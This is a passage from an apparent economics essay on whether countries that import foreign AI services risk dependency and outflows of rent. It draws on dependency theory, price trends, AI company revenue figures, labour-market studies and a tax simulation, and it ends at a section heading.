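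*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) comes close to this view in discussing Spain and Chile. It argues that both countries can develop useful applications and expertise while depending on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chips, cloud services and models. In Chile, foreign investment in data centres could help the economy and still deepen dependence if foreign companies collect the highest rents. The two cases illustrate a framework and do not test it, but they suggest that Frank's prediction of general stagnation is the wrong starting point.

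### How well did the predictions hold up?

Later studies support Prebisch's claim about prices, with qualifications. Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang calculated in 1988 that non-fuel commodity prices had fallen by about 0.6 per cent a year relative to the prices of manufactures since 1900, or roughly 40 per cent in all. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (2010), David Harvey and colleagues followed 25 commodities, some back to 1650, and found that relative prices fell over the long run for 11 and rose for none.

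Prebisch's figures probably overstated the decline. British import prices included freight, which became much cheaper in the late nineteenth century, so Argentine wheat could cost less in Liverpool without its grower receiving less. He also acknowledged that the figures did not account for improvements in manufactured goods. And a country can still develop when its commodity prices fall if it can learn to sell something else.

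Frank's claim held up much less well. At first, statistical studies by Volker Bornschier, Christopher Chase-Dunn and others seemed to confirm it. They found that among countries receiving similar amounts of new foreign investment, those with more foreign capital already in place grew more slowly. In *Growth Effects of Foreign and Domestic Investment* (1992), the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh showed that these researchers had misread their result.

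Suppose two countries each receive 10 million dollars of new foreign investment. One already has 100 million of foreign capital and the other has 200 million. Foreign capital grows by 10 per cent in the first country and 5 per cent in the second. If foreign capital helps an economy, the second country should grow more slowly, because its foreign capital is growing more slowly. The pattern that seemed to show harm is therefore what we would expect if foreign investment did some good. Firebaugh found, however, that domestic investment did more good.

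A narrower version of the claim survived. Jeffrey Kentor and Terry Boswell reported in 2003 that countries that relied heavily on investors from one foreign country grew more slowly in the long run. If that also holds for technology, an importing country would be safer with providers from several countries than with one dominant supplier. But these studies measured foreign ownership of assets inside a country, and renting a model from abroad may involve no such investment.

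The Marxist Bill Warren attacked the theory in *Imperialism: Pioneer of Capitalism* (1980), arguing that foreign capital had spread industry through the poorer countries and that their dependence was weakening. Manufacturing had indeed grown quickly in many of them since 1945. Brazil's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year between 1968 and 1973 while its government welcomed multinationals. But Warren was too confident that dependence was weakening, since Latin America suffered a debt crisis in the 1980s in which income per head fell for most of the decade.

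East Asia is even harder to reconcile with Frank. South Korea and Taiwan traded heavily with the United States and Japan, depended on foreign technology and became rich. A defender of Frank could reply that Korea's government kept most foreign owners out, but that doesn't explain Singapore, which built much of its manufacturing on foreign multinationals.

Cardoso, Faletto and Evans's work fits all these cases, because they never said that dependence stops growth. But a theory that fits both Brazil's boom and its debt crisis is hard to refute. Cardoso made no apology for this, and in 1977 he complained that American scholars had turned an approach to history into a set of variables for statistical testing. His version helps identify which local groups might side with foreign providers, but it doesn't predict whether an importing country will end up richer.

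The success stories may also be less reassuring about AI than they look. Foreign factories in Singapore hired local workers, who learnt skills they could take elsewhere. Accountants learn nothing from a foreign AI service that replaces their department. Local engineers who adapt the model for other firms would learn something, but there would probably be fewer of them.

### What have researchers tested about digital dependence?

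Michael Kwet applied similar ideas to technology companies in *Digital Colonialism* (2019), much of which is about South Africa. He argued that American companies dominate the software, hardware and networks on which other countries' digital economies run. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites his later work for the claim that Western companies use their technical lead to take over markets elsewhere, often at the expense of local innovation. These companies' large market shares are easy to show, but showing that they held back local innovation would require estimating what local firms would have done without them, since cheap foreign software may have helped as many start-ups as it destroyed.

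*The Costs of Connection* (2019), by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, argues that companies now take data from everyday life as though it were free for the taking, much as colonial powers seized land. Companies do this to Americans and Chinese as well as to Brazilians, so the argument is about companies and the people they track. It does little to predict what happens to a country that pays for AI.

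Cecilia Rikap's work is easier to check. In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), she argues that a few companies draw on research by many universities and smaller firms but keep most of the returns. She and Bengt-Åke Lundvall found in publication and patent records that large technology companies write papers with outside researchers far more often than they share patents with them. This is good evidence about who owns the knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much rent the owners collect from importing countries, which also depends on what competitors charge.

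The most thorough recent fieldwork on AI covers the people who label and check its data. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, studied this work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela. Some companies hire workers through online marketplaces, while others use contractors that resemble ordinary firms and offer more stability. Outsourced workers were at a disadvantage under every arrangement, especially in poorer countries, though the effect on pay and job security varied. These findings support the claim that poorer countries do badly paid work for the AI industry, but they don't show what happens when those countries buy its products.

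Most of the other recent writing relies on analogy. Azeez (2026), in *Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants*, warns that American investment may repeat older patterns of technological dependence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which draws lessons from the struggle over oil, reports a concern that products sold as "sovereign AI" can conceal reliance on American companies. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation as a possible new layer of dependence. The partnership offers poorer countries grants, technical support and credits for using AI models. The paper suggests that independent evaluation and testing tools that work with any provider's model would reduce the risk of dependence. These risks are plausible, but a country can rely on a foreign supplier for years and still get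 a good price.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke expects rich countries to profit from poorly paid work elsewhere, including that of Kenyan data workers who earn one or two dollars an hour. He also argues that competition and free open-source models stop the leading AI companies from charging enough to cover their costs. This second claim creates a problem for the first. If he is right about the competition, much of the gain from cheap labour must go not to model developers but to others, such as chip makers or customers who buy AI below cost, and some of those customers are in the countries he expects to lose.

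### Do falling AI prices refute Prebisch?

Prebisch accepted that his argument would have been wrong if prices had fallen as productivity rose, because Latin America then "would have had no economic advantage in industrializing". If AI providers pass their gains on to customers through lower prices, an importing country can share in the progress without building its own models. If they keep the gains as lasting mark-ups, Prebisch's argument applies to AI.

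A provider's rent can rise even as its price falls, so measuring rent requires data on costs as well as prices. In the office-worker example, the cheap service cost 9,000 a year to supply and sold for 10,000. If better technology cut the provider's cost to 900, the effect on rent would depend on how far the fee fell. If competition brought it down to 1,000, customers would get almost all the benefit. If it fell only to 5,000, customers would pay half as much as before, but the provider's rent would rise from 1,000 to 4,100.

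Prices have fallen. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a million tokens cost 60 dollars with GPT-3 in 2020 and 10 cents with the far more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025.

The trend since then is less clear. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to estimate what customers pay for a given level of capability. That price fell by an estimated 40 per cent or so a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 per cent. The average posted price rose slightly, so customers gained because new models did more for about the same money. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

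Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which matters more to an employer replacing a worker. Halving the price of a token saves nothing if the model uses twice as many. Zhu's data did not establish a fall in the price per task, but they relied on token counts from a single date and covered few of the best-value models. Other researchers cited by Zhu estimate that the cost of completing tasks at the cheapest end of the market has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

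Zhu's main results stop just as a new round of price cuts begins. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by 80 per cent. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company said its models had become cheaper to run and that it was passing on the savings. In September it priced two GPT-6 models at half their predecessors' prices or less, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October at half its predecessor's price. *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026), a Chinese business report, says that Terra also cut the cost per task to about a third on one test of professional work.

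The average price that American businesses paid for a million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites these figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Some of the fall came from price cuts and some from customers switching to simpler models. The switching matters because a provider has trouble keeping a high mark-up on its best model when a cheaper one will do.

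Anthropic does not appear to be earning large rents. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, its operating margin was 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the previous quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. OpenAI was on course to burn through $14 billion in 2026, according to an estimate in *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, 2026). While providers sell below their full cost, their investors are in effect subsidising the countries that import AI.

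But Prebisch's argument was about incomes in the industrial countries as a whole, and the AI companies' suppliers are doing better than the AI companies. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The extra money went to the companies that own the computers, and some of it presumably reached the makers of their chips. Nvidia, the largest of these, reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the financial year ending in January 2025. Researchers gain too, and Timcke reports signing bonuses of more than $100 million for the most sought-after.

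An importing country's payments can therefore fund high incomes abroad even when the provider earns no rent. A tax on the provider's profits would then collect nothing, because the provider has already paid the money to its suppliers. This resembles the pattern Prebisch described, though Nvidia's margin may shrink as rivals build more chips.

The most capable models are the other possible source of lasting mark-ups. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* finds that prices keep falling for cheap and mid-range models but hold steady or fall more slowly for the best ones. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, costs ten times as much per token as GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI for most of 2026, and Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that the company "probably has some pricing power", though the advantage was "wearing down".

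Zhu's figures suggest that the premium for quality is shrinking. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much in the earliest data and about 1.6 times as much in the latest. The premium can shrink even as the gap between the cheapest and most expensive models widens, because companies now sell a wider range of models. Competition from open-weight models also limits how long a premium can last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models running on consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less earlier. Employers who are content with last year's capability can therefore use an open model instead of paying a foreign provider's mark-up. So far, only 3.6 per cent of American businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

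For routine office work, the evidence so far goes against Prebisch, because customers have received much of the gain. For work that only the newest models can do, it is too early to say. Providers have been competing for market share for only a few years, and Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If several competitors fail, the survivors will have the power to raise prices and a reason to do so.

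Cheap AI could also hurt some countries whose exports compete with it. The Philippines earns a large part of its export income from call centres and other office work. If an AI service can do the same work, its price limits what foreign customers will pay Filipino workers. When the AI gets cheaper, the country saves on the AI it buys but earns less from its exports. Its terms of trade could therefore worsen even if providers pass on every saving. Prebisch feared the same outcome for a different reason. Countries that mainly export copper or tourism are less exposed.

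Lower prices don't necessarily reduce payments abroad, either. Axios reports that companies have spent more on AI in total as prices fell, because they use much more of it. Higher spending alone doesn't show exploitation, since customers may simply be buying more of something useful. But it does mean that a country can become more dependent even as it gets better terms, which fits Cardoso's and Evans's theories better than Prebisch's.

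Rentier theory and dependency theory differ most on whether a government should tax foreign providers. A rentier theorist would worry that the revenue might free the government from relying on its citizens, while a dependency theorist would welcome it as a way to keep more of the gains in the country.

| In an importing country | Rentier theory | Dependency theory |
|---|---|---|
| The government collects little from foreign providers | It needs its people's taxes, so it has to listen to them | It also needs the providers, so it favours them and their local partners |
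| The government collects a lot from them | It needs citizens less, and they lose influence | It has more money to develop local firms and skills |
| AI becomes cheap | There is little rent for a government to live on | Prebisch's main objection weakens, but foreigners still control the technology |
| Who loses influence | Citizens in general | Workers and firms outside the coalition with foreign providers |
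| Evidence that would support the theory | Revenue from providers replaces taxes on citizens, and ministers face less scrutiny | Policy follows the providers' interests while citizens still pay most of the tax |

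## How much do countries pay for imported AI, and is it replacing their workers?

The forecast starts from a country that has handed much of its work to foreign AI providers, but at the end of 2026 no country is known to have done this. Payments to foreign providers are growing fast, but in a typical importing country they are probably still well under 1 per cent of national income. Firms in some rich countries appear to be hiring fewer junior staff. India and the Philippines, the two best-known exporters of office work, were still adding jobs in 2025.

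### What do foreign customers pay?

Anthropic's securities filings give the clearest figures because they separate American revenue from the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, the company earned $23.5 billion in the United States and $9.8 billion, or 29 per cent of the total, elsewhere, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) puts the foreign share at about a third in 2025, and Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) gives total revenue of $4.6 billion for that year. Foreign customers therefore paid Anthropic roughly $1.5 billion in 2025 and more than six times as much in the first nine months of 2026.

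Most of this money seems to come from businesses. Usage charges, rather than subscriptions, made up almost four fifths of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months. About 250 customers had each paid it more than $10 million over the previous year, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A small country's AI bill could therefore change a lot because of decisions at a few large companies.

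OpenAI's foreign revenue is harder to estimate. Its total revenue was running at $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may not measure revenue in the same way. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile for investors, puts the company's revenue for April to June at $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. Either sales jumped in the summer or the $40 billion figure is generous.

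Where ChatGPT's users live also doesn't show where OpenAI's revenue comes from, because most of them use the free version. Muppidi's *OpenAI’s International Conundrum* cites an estimate that nearly 90 per cent of users live outside the United States and Canada. Businesses supply more than half of the company's revenue. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) names the UK and Germany as leading business markets outside the United States.

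These figures still give a rough range for what foreign customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI, from $32 billion to $56 billion a year. If 29 per cent of Anthropic's $17 billion in revenue for July to September came from abroad, foreign customers were paying it at a rate of about $20 billion a year. If the same share of OpenAI's $40 billion in revenue came from abroad, that would add about $12 billion. If OpenAI's revenue instead followed the location of its users, it would add $36 billion.

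Economies outside the United States produce about $90 trillion a year, so even the higher figure is about 0.06 per cent of their output. A few countries could pay much more than this average, and Britain is a likely one because it has so many business customers. Its GDP is about $4 trillion, and roughly half of that goes to employees as pay and employers' contributions. The companies' published figures do not give Britain's share, so the table uses two assumptions.

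| Britain's share of foreign payments | Payments a year | Share of GDP | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its economy | $1.4–2.5 billion | 0.04–0.06% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Four times that | $5.6–9.9 billion | 0.14–0.25% | 0.28–0.50% |

These estimates omit Google, Microsoft and the Chinese providers, which sell much of their AI as part of larger products. But if the true payments were three times as large, Britain would still pay less than 1 per cent of GDP, even on the second assumption. By comparison, Japan spent about 4 per cent of GDP on imported fuel in 2024.

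The speed of growth is a better reason to take the forecast seriously than the amount. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. As Nolan points out, its growth has slowed, from 144 per cent between the first and second quarters to 47 per cent between the second and third. If both companies' foreign revenue kept growing at 47 per cent a quarter, it would be more than 20 times as large after two years, and Britain would be paying around 1 per cent of GDP on the first assumption. Few companies have sustained such growth from so large a base, but Anthropic has already grown faster than almost anyone would have thought plausible in 2024, when its annual revenue was $386 million.

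### Why don't trade statistics show these payments?

A country's trade statistics should be a better source than the accounts of two companies, but they sort services into categories that predate the AI industry. When a firm pays to use a model on a foreign company's servers, the payment belongs under computer services, together with data storage and ordinary programming. If the firm pays for the right to copy or resell the model, the payment belongs under charges for the use of intellectual property, together with film rights and drug patents. Both categories were growing long before ChatGPT, so an increase in either is weak evidence of growing AI imports.

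Cloud companies make the payments even harder to trace. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney. A British insurer can use Anthropic's models through its Amazon account and pay for them on the same bill as its data storage. If a British subsidiary of Amazon sends the bill, the insurer has bought a domestic service. The import takes place later, when the subsidiary pays its American parent. That payment may cover dozens of products, and the two companies agree the price, often with tax in mind.

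Countries can also import AI inside other software. When a foreign maker of accounting software adds an AI assistant and raises its subscription price by a fifth, the customer's country records higher software imports. Part of the increase goes to the model's supplier, but the customer may not know which company that is.

Payments within a multinational cause a different problem. Suppose a bank in New York buys an AI service that its London staff also use. Head office may charge the London branch a share of the cost, include it in a general management fee, or charge nothing. The provider may count the whole sale as American, so Anthropic's 29 per cent could understate how much of its service people use abroad.

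Ireland shows how misleading the official categories can be. It has only about five million people but is among the world's largest importers of intellectual property, because multinationals' Irish subsidiaries pay enormous sums to related companies to use their technology. These payments mostly reflect where multinationals choose to hold their patents, so using them to measure dependence on foreign technology would make the Irish look like the most dependent people in Europe.

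Provider revenue is also an imperfect measure of how much money leaves a country. It can overstate the amount, because if an American company runs its model in a data centre in Frankfurt, some of what German customers pay goes to local electricity suppliers and staff. It can also understate the amount, because a cloud company that resells a model may keep part of the price, so customers pay more than the model's developer receives. A firm that downloads an open-weight model pays its developer no fee, but it may still rent foreign computers to run it.

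Under the revised international standard for national accounts, which the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted in 2025, countries should identify AI separately within investment in software. Most will not apply the standard until about the end of the decade. Even then, a monthly fee for a foreign model will usually count as a running cost instead of an investment, so much of the spending on imported AI could still be missing from the AI figures.

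### Which countries use AI the most?

Microsoft estimated that about a quarter of working-age people in the richer "global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14 per cent in the "global South". The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 64 per cent. The United States had only 28 per cent, even though it builds the leading models.

User counts don't show how much each person uses AI, so OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* measures how much reasoning the company's models do for people in each country, on the assumption that harder questions need more reasoning. Among the roughly 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, people in the leading countries use three times as much reasoning as people in the lagging ones. A typical heavy user uses seven times as much as a typical user. India and the United States have the most users, while Singapore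 and the Netherlands are among the leaders relative to population.

A threefold gap is small next to the difference in income between, say, the Netherlands and India. But the comparison leaves out countries with few ChatGPT users, where the gap is presumably largest. Anthropic's September 2025 index of Claude use showed a much wider spread. Singaporeans used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest, while Indians used it about a quarter as much as their share would suggest. Claude's users are disproportionately programmers and other professionals, so the index probably exaggerates the gap in everyday AI use.

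International organisations expect such gaps to make countries' incomes diverge. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), simulated AI's effects and found that it could raise growth in rich countries by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) titled its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific *The Next Great Divergence*. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's corporate spending on research and development.

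Poor countries start with several disadvantages. Ahmed, in *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, reports that fewer than a quarter of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity reliable enough for digital operations. In Kenya, small farming businesses name power cuts and the price of data as their main obstacles to using AI advice. Ahmed also describes an UNCTAD warning, similar to dependency theory, that a country will learn little from supplying cheap data and importing the systems that use it to make decisions.

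These organisations worry mainly about countries that use too little AI, while the rentier forecast is about countries that come to rely on it too heavily. For now, the two problems affect different countries. Rich importers such as Singapore and the Netherlands are the most likely to spend heavily on AI, and also the most likely to have firms that profit from using it. A country where few firms can run AI has little to fear from providers' fees, though it could still lose export orders to foreign competitors that use it.

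### Have workers in rich importing countries lost their jobs?

A country could pay little for imported AI and still have many workers replaced by it. As AI gets cheaper, a country's spending on it becomes a poorer guide to its effect on the labour market. In the earlier example, an employer could replace an office worker for 10,000 a year. At that price in dollars, if every dollar that foreign customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI went towards replacing somebody, those payments would account for between 3 and 6 million of the roughly 3.4 billion jobs outside the United States. At 1,000 dollars a job, they would account for ten times as many. The true number is probably a good deal lower, because much of the money pays for tools that help people who keep their jobs.

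The most common figures in this debate are estimates of exposure, meaning how much work AI could affect. In 2024 IMF economists estimated that about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries were exposed, compared with 40 per cent in emerging economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. They expected about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries to benefit. For example, a surgeon and a typist can both be highly exposed, but only the typist's job is at risk. Exposure estimates are useful for deciding where to look for job losses, but they don't measure how many jobs have been lost.

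Company statements are closer to events but not much more reliable. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. This was almost exactly what the forecast described, a European employer replacing people with an American model. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Employers have reason to overstate AI savings to investors and understate layoffs to governments.

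Denmark has some of the best measurements, because researchers there can match surveys to official records of everyone's pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI might affect, including accountants, software developers and customer-support staff. Most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and those who did saved about 3 per cent of their time. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than about 2 per cent.

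A British study by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found more of an effect. It used job advertisements and online career profiles from 2021 to 2025 to compare firms whose staff did a lot of work that language models can do with firms whose staff did less of it. After ChatGPT's release, employment at the more exposed firms fell by about 4.5 per cent relative to the others, and junior employment by 5.8 per cent. This looks like the early stage that Drago and Laine describe, in which firms hire fewer juniors before they dismiss anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in American payroll records among workers aged 22 to 25.

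The British result may not be entirely due to AI. Technology and finance firms are among the most exposed to AI, and many of them overhired during the pandemic and were cutting back as interest rates rose. Comparing exposed firms with others cannot fully separate these pressures from the effect of AI, because both affected the same firms. The Danish result mostly concerns people who already had jobs, so it would be less likely to reveal that firms had stopped recruiting graduates. Its data also end in 2024, before AI agents could take over long tasks.

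Neither study finds AI replacing workers on anything near the scale the forecast assumes. If foreign AI had already replaced much of a rich country's labour, many people would be unemployed or would have stopped looking for work. Yet in Ireland, for instance, unemployment is still only about 5 per cent. A fall in hiring can take years to affect the unemployment rate, but the replacement of much of the workforce would be visible in it.

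### Are India and the Philippines losing their export jobs?

India and the Philippines could lose export earnings as well as jobs. In the Philippines, call centres and related services earned about $38 billion in 2024 and $40 billion in 2025, according to their industry association. Those earnings are around 8 per cent of GDP. The industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and 1.9 million in 2025.

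Those totals also allow a simple check on whether cheap AI is pushing down what foreign customers will pay. Revenue per worker was about $21,000 in both years, so there was no sign that prices had collapsed. But it hadn't risen with inflation, which might be an early effect of competition from AI or might only reflect the industry hiring more junior staff.

IMF economists estimate that about 14 per cent of Filipino workers are in jobs that AI could displace. That is several times the number who work in call centres, so most of the people at risk serve domestic customers, including clerks in shops, banks and government offices. Ahmed notes that clerical jobs in developing countries are often the way into formal employment for women and young people, who may otherwise end up in informal work. A shift into informal work would barely register in the unemployment rate, because people without unemployment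 benefit can rarely afford to stay out of work.

India's technology industry employed about 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025, 126,000 more than a year before, according to Nasscom, its trade association. Hiring had slowed sharply since the boom of 2021–22, when the industry added about 450,000 people. But the slowdown began in 2023, when American and European clients cut their budgets and before AI could do much of the work. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian company in the industry, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that AI was the reason. That may be true, but the company sells its employees' time to foreign clients, so it has a reason not to say that AI could replace them.

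Losing this industry would hurt India's trade far more than its total employment. The industry employs only about 1 per cent of Indian workers but earned about $224 billion from exports that year, more than a quarter of everything India sold abroad. Those earnings help pay for imported oil and would have to help pay for imported AI.

The figures for both countries come from trade associations, which have an interest in sounding confident, and they end before the most capable agents of 2026 came into use. They show that neither industry had shrunk after two and a half years of ChatGPT and its rivals. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen now that AI can do a day's software work without help.

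If these jobs do disappear, the money may not move as the forecast describes. An Indian contractor might keep its American client, replace half its programmers with a foreign model and pay the provider out of what it used to spend on wages, so that money would leave India as fees. But the client could also cancel the contract and buy the AI itself. India would then lose the export income, the wages and the taxes on them without importing any AI, and its government would have no AI fees to tax.

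## How much of a country's income could leave as payment for AI?

No country has yet handed much of its work to foreign AI, so economists have to model the cost. The most detailed model of a country that pays for foreign AI is Wossnig's simulation, which uses Britain as its main example. In its standard version, about 13 per cent of GDP goes abroad as rent each year. For Britain today that would be about $520 billion, almost five times the combined worldwide annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026.

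### How does a mark-up become 13 per cent of output?

Wossnig simulates 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment in the simulation is someone else's income and every asset has an owner, so the simulation still accounts for money that goes abroad.

In the simulation, production has a routine part, where workers work alongside robots, and a cognitive part, where office and professional workers work alongside AI that runs on servers. The share of tasks done by machines then rises from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent in the routine part and 99 per cent in the cognitive part. This rise is an assumption, so the simulation explores the consequences of nearly complete automation but does not predict it.

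A robot has to be where the work is, and rival manufacturers can make similar machines, so competition pushes its return down to an ordinary level. The same goes for servers. An AI model is harder to copy, so its foreign owner can charge more than the cost of the computing and the remaining staff. Wossnig sets this mark-up at 25 per cent of the value added (the value of output minus what is bought from other firms) in the cognitive part of the economy. That part ends up producing about 52 per cent of the country's output, so the mark-up equals 13.1 per cent of the country's output.

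Firms pay the rent abroad as a licence fee, which they can deduct from their profits before tax. If a British insurer makes 100 before paying a fee of 60, it owes corporation tax on only 40. In the simulation, competition eventually removes nearly all the remaining profit, so corporation tax raises almost nothing.

The foreign owner then has to spend the money on the country's assets, because the standard version of the model has no trade in goods. It buys shares in local firms, and foreign ownership of the capital stock climbs towards 80 per cent while AI is spreading, then settles at 69 per cent. The rent drives this foreign ownership. In a simpler version without the rent, foreigners start with 60 per cent of the capital, but local savers and the government gradually buy them out.

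The 69 per cent figure applies to the very long run. The simulation runs for 600 periods, and its depreciation rates imply that each period is a year.

### Which taxes reach the rent?

Wossnig compares the long-run results of several policies in this economy. The last column shows wealth inequality among households, from 0 (all have the same wealth) to 1 (one household has everything).

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, % of output | Foreign-owned share of capital | Wealth inequality (Gini) |
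|---|---|---|---|
| No new taxes, computing at home | 0.0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| No new taxes, most computing abroad | 0.0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% digital services levy on AI | 3.7 | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% withholding tax on the rent, rebated to residents | 4.0 | 40% | 0.506 |
| Robot tax, digital levy and computing at home | 5.2 | 48% | 0.531 |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots can't leave the country while they work in it, but it doesn't capture the rent. Moving computing onshore makes no difference in the long run, because by then competition has driven down the return on servers, and the rent goes to the model's owner wherever the servers are. Wossnig still sees some value in domestic computing, for resilience and for the tax it would yield during the transition, while returns on servers are high.

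The 10 per cent digital levy raises 3.7 per cent of output, so it must fall on income worth about 37 per cent of output, nearly three times the rent. Much of it therefore falls on ordinary income from AI computing. That may be why it slows foreign purchases of shares less than the withholding tax does, although the two taxes raise similar amounts. The government saves the revenue from the levy, which raises its net worth from 0.9 to 2.8 times annual output. It pays the revenue from the withholding tax directly to residents, which reduces inequality but adds nothing to public savings.

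Both rates are illustrative, and tax treaties often keep withholding taxes well below 30 per cent. Even at these rates, Britain would depend less on the revenue than Norway does on oil. The full package would raise 5.2 per cent of output, which is about 15 per cent of revenue for a government that collects 35 per cent of output in total. Oil provides twice that share in Norway.

### What changes if the owner lives in the country?

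Wossnig also runs the simulation with the same technology and mark-up but a domestic owner, as in the United States, so the rent goes to residents who own shares. Foreign ownership stays flat, and the Gini coefficient for wealth rises to about 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owner is foreign. The richest tenth hold about 47 per cent of the wealth, compared with 44 per cent under foreign ownership.

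The importing country looks more equal only because the people who collect the rent live abroad, and its own residents are no better off for that. Where the owners live matters for policy, however, because the country can impose a wealth tax on owners who live there but not on a company in San Francisco. With a domestic owner, a 5 per cent wealth tax brings inequality back down to about the level of the foreign-owner case.

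### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 25 per cent mark-up is the most important assumption. Wossnig bases it loosely on a contested estimate that American firms' average mark-up over marginal cost rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to about 61 per cent in 2016. With the cognitive part at about half of output, each extra 10 points of mark-up sends roughly another 5 per cent of output abroad as rent, but the ranking of the taxes stays the same for mark-ups between 10 and 40 per cent.

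If the owner can raise the mark-up as firms come to depend on AI, the rent reaches about a quarter of output. If AI-run businesses also displace firms that employ people, it approaches half. Wossnig therefore calls the 13 per cent a floor, but this is hard to accept because the rent can fall to zero in another extension, where competition can reduce the mark-up. Wossnig also acknowledges that AI companies' recent losses make a lasting mark-up of 25 per cent look uncertain.

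In that extension, foreign ownership falls towards zero along with the rent. Wages' share of income barely changes, because the owners of computing also get part of what the AI company loses. Competition, including from open-weight models, can therefore keep the country's firms locally owned as effectively as a tax can, but it raises no revenue for the government.

The lack of trade matters most for the ownership result. A country can pay foreigners with goods or with assets, and the standard version allows only assets. Wossnig also tries letting the owner take the rent as goods. If it takes all of the rent that way, foreigners end up owning none of the capital, but the country invests less and its output settles at 70 to 75 per cent of the level without trade. The paper suggests that taking half as goods is realistic, since foreign companies in mature economies reinvest roughly 40 to 60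 per cent of their earnings there. The 69 per cent is therefore the top of the range for a rent of this size. This extension still has no exchange rate, so it leaves out the weaker currency that would help exporters earn the money to pay for AI.

Two extensions also let the company respond to a tax. In one, it offers less AI when it keeps less of the rent, and output can settle at 78 per cent of its untaxed level when both the digital levy and the withholding tax are in place. This is a bigger problem for the paper's recommendations than Wossnig acknowledges. The two taxes together would raise less than 8 per cent of output, so if the loss were that large, the country would lose far more in output than it gained in revenue. Wossnig describes the size of the loss as illustrative.

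In the other extension, the company changes where it records its income, for example by charging British customers through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. As shifting income gets easier, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 per cent. Rules on where companies record their income would therefore matter more than the location of their servers.

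The simulation leaves out politics, so the owner never lobbies or threatens to leave, its home government never retaliates, and no citizen votes. The results therefore can't show whether a government that collected the rent would neglect its people, which is the central claim of the rentier forecast. They are also a weak guide to jobs, because unemployment varies by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much of the fall in demand for labour becomes job losses instead of lower wages. Wossnig names this split as the assumption with the weakest evidence.

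### Could a lot of income leave without any rent?

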